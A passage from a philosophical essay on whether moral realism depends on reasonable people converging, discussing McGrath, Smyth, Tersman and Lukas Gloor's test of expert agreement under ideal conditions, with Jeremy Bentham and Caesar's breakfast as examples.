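The drawback is that moral facts become facts about what works, so Sterelny and Fraser, like Kitcher and Wong, must say whose cooperation counts. We can't settle this by looking at which groups survived, because groups that cooperated among themselves to exploit outsiders often did well.

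### Realism without agreement

If agreement is such uncertain evidence for moral truth, realists might do better not to rely on it. McGrath argues in *Moral Realism without Convergence* that realists do not have to predict that reasonable people will come to agree. They are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, such as the claim that people who knew all the facts, including the moral ones, would agree about morals. That claim is true by definition and implies nothing about anyone's psychology. Realists can reject the nontrivial claim that people who knew all the non-moral facts and reasoned logically would agree.

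Outside morality, there are facts on which opinion may never converge. Historians could argue forever about whether Julius Caesar ate an egg on the morning of his death, but nobody would conclude from this that there is no fact about whether he did.

Caesar's breakfast also shows a problem with this answer. Historians who realised that the evidence was lost would stop having opinions about what he ate, but realists usually want to keep their moral opinions. Smyth points out that the harder a realist says moral truths are to find, the less reason she has to think she has found any. She can reply that people can find some moral truths but not others. Cruelty might be like the shape of the Earth, and the best distribution of wealth like Caesar's breakfast. This position is consistent, but she would have to be much less confident in her views about wealth than most people are.

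A realist could instead say that the most disputed questions have no definite answer. But as Tersman mentions, the most competent people should then notice this and stop taking sides, whereas philosophers still defend firm, opposing views on such questions.

### What agreement among experts would show

Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, says he would accept a modest, naturalist kind of moral realism if philosophically skilled people who reflected in the best possible conditions largely agreed about what makes the world better. They would have advanced AI advisers and as much time as they wanted. Gloor expects that they would disagree.

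Gloor takes seriously three reasons why even this agreement would not establish realism with much confidence:

- Nobody has defined the best possible conditions precisely, and a small change to them might produce a different result.
- The experts might happen to share the same subjective values.
- What thoughtful people find self-evident changes over time. Experts born in the seventeenth century might have agreed on something else.

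He has an answer to each. Perhaps the experts would agree under any sensible version of the conditions. Even if their agreement came from shared values, it would show that moral reflection leads them all to the same conclusions, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to reflect. And some earlier thinkers were far-sighted. Jeremy Bentham, born in 1748, opposed slavery, argued for women's equal rights and the protection of animals, and wrote privately in favour of decriminalising homosexual acts.

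The last answer is weak because people who now hold these views are likely to remember Bentham for having held them early, while his equally clever contemporaries who reached other conclusions get less attention. Gloor also counts people as talking about morality only if they try to be impartial. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes agreement easier to reach and so less informative. People who all want to help everyone equally would probably agree that racism is wrong even if there were no independent moral truth.

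A non-naturalist might object that Gloor sets the wrong standard, since every expert could agree and still be mistaken. Gloor replies that he doesn't understand what it would mean for a moral claim to be true if people could be wrong about it even in the best conditions for thinking. His reply comes close to making agreement part of what moral truth is, and someone who accepts it no longer needs agreement as evidence of a separate truth.

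For someone who does need such evidence, the experts' backgrounds matter more than their number. Human experts share an evolutionary history, and most have probably read the same books. If Darwin's bee-like people had developed philosophy without contact with ours, and had come to think that killing their brothers was wrong, shared values would be much less likely to explain their agreement with us.
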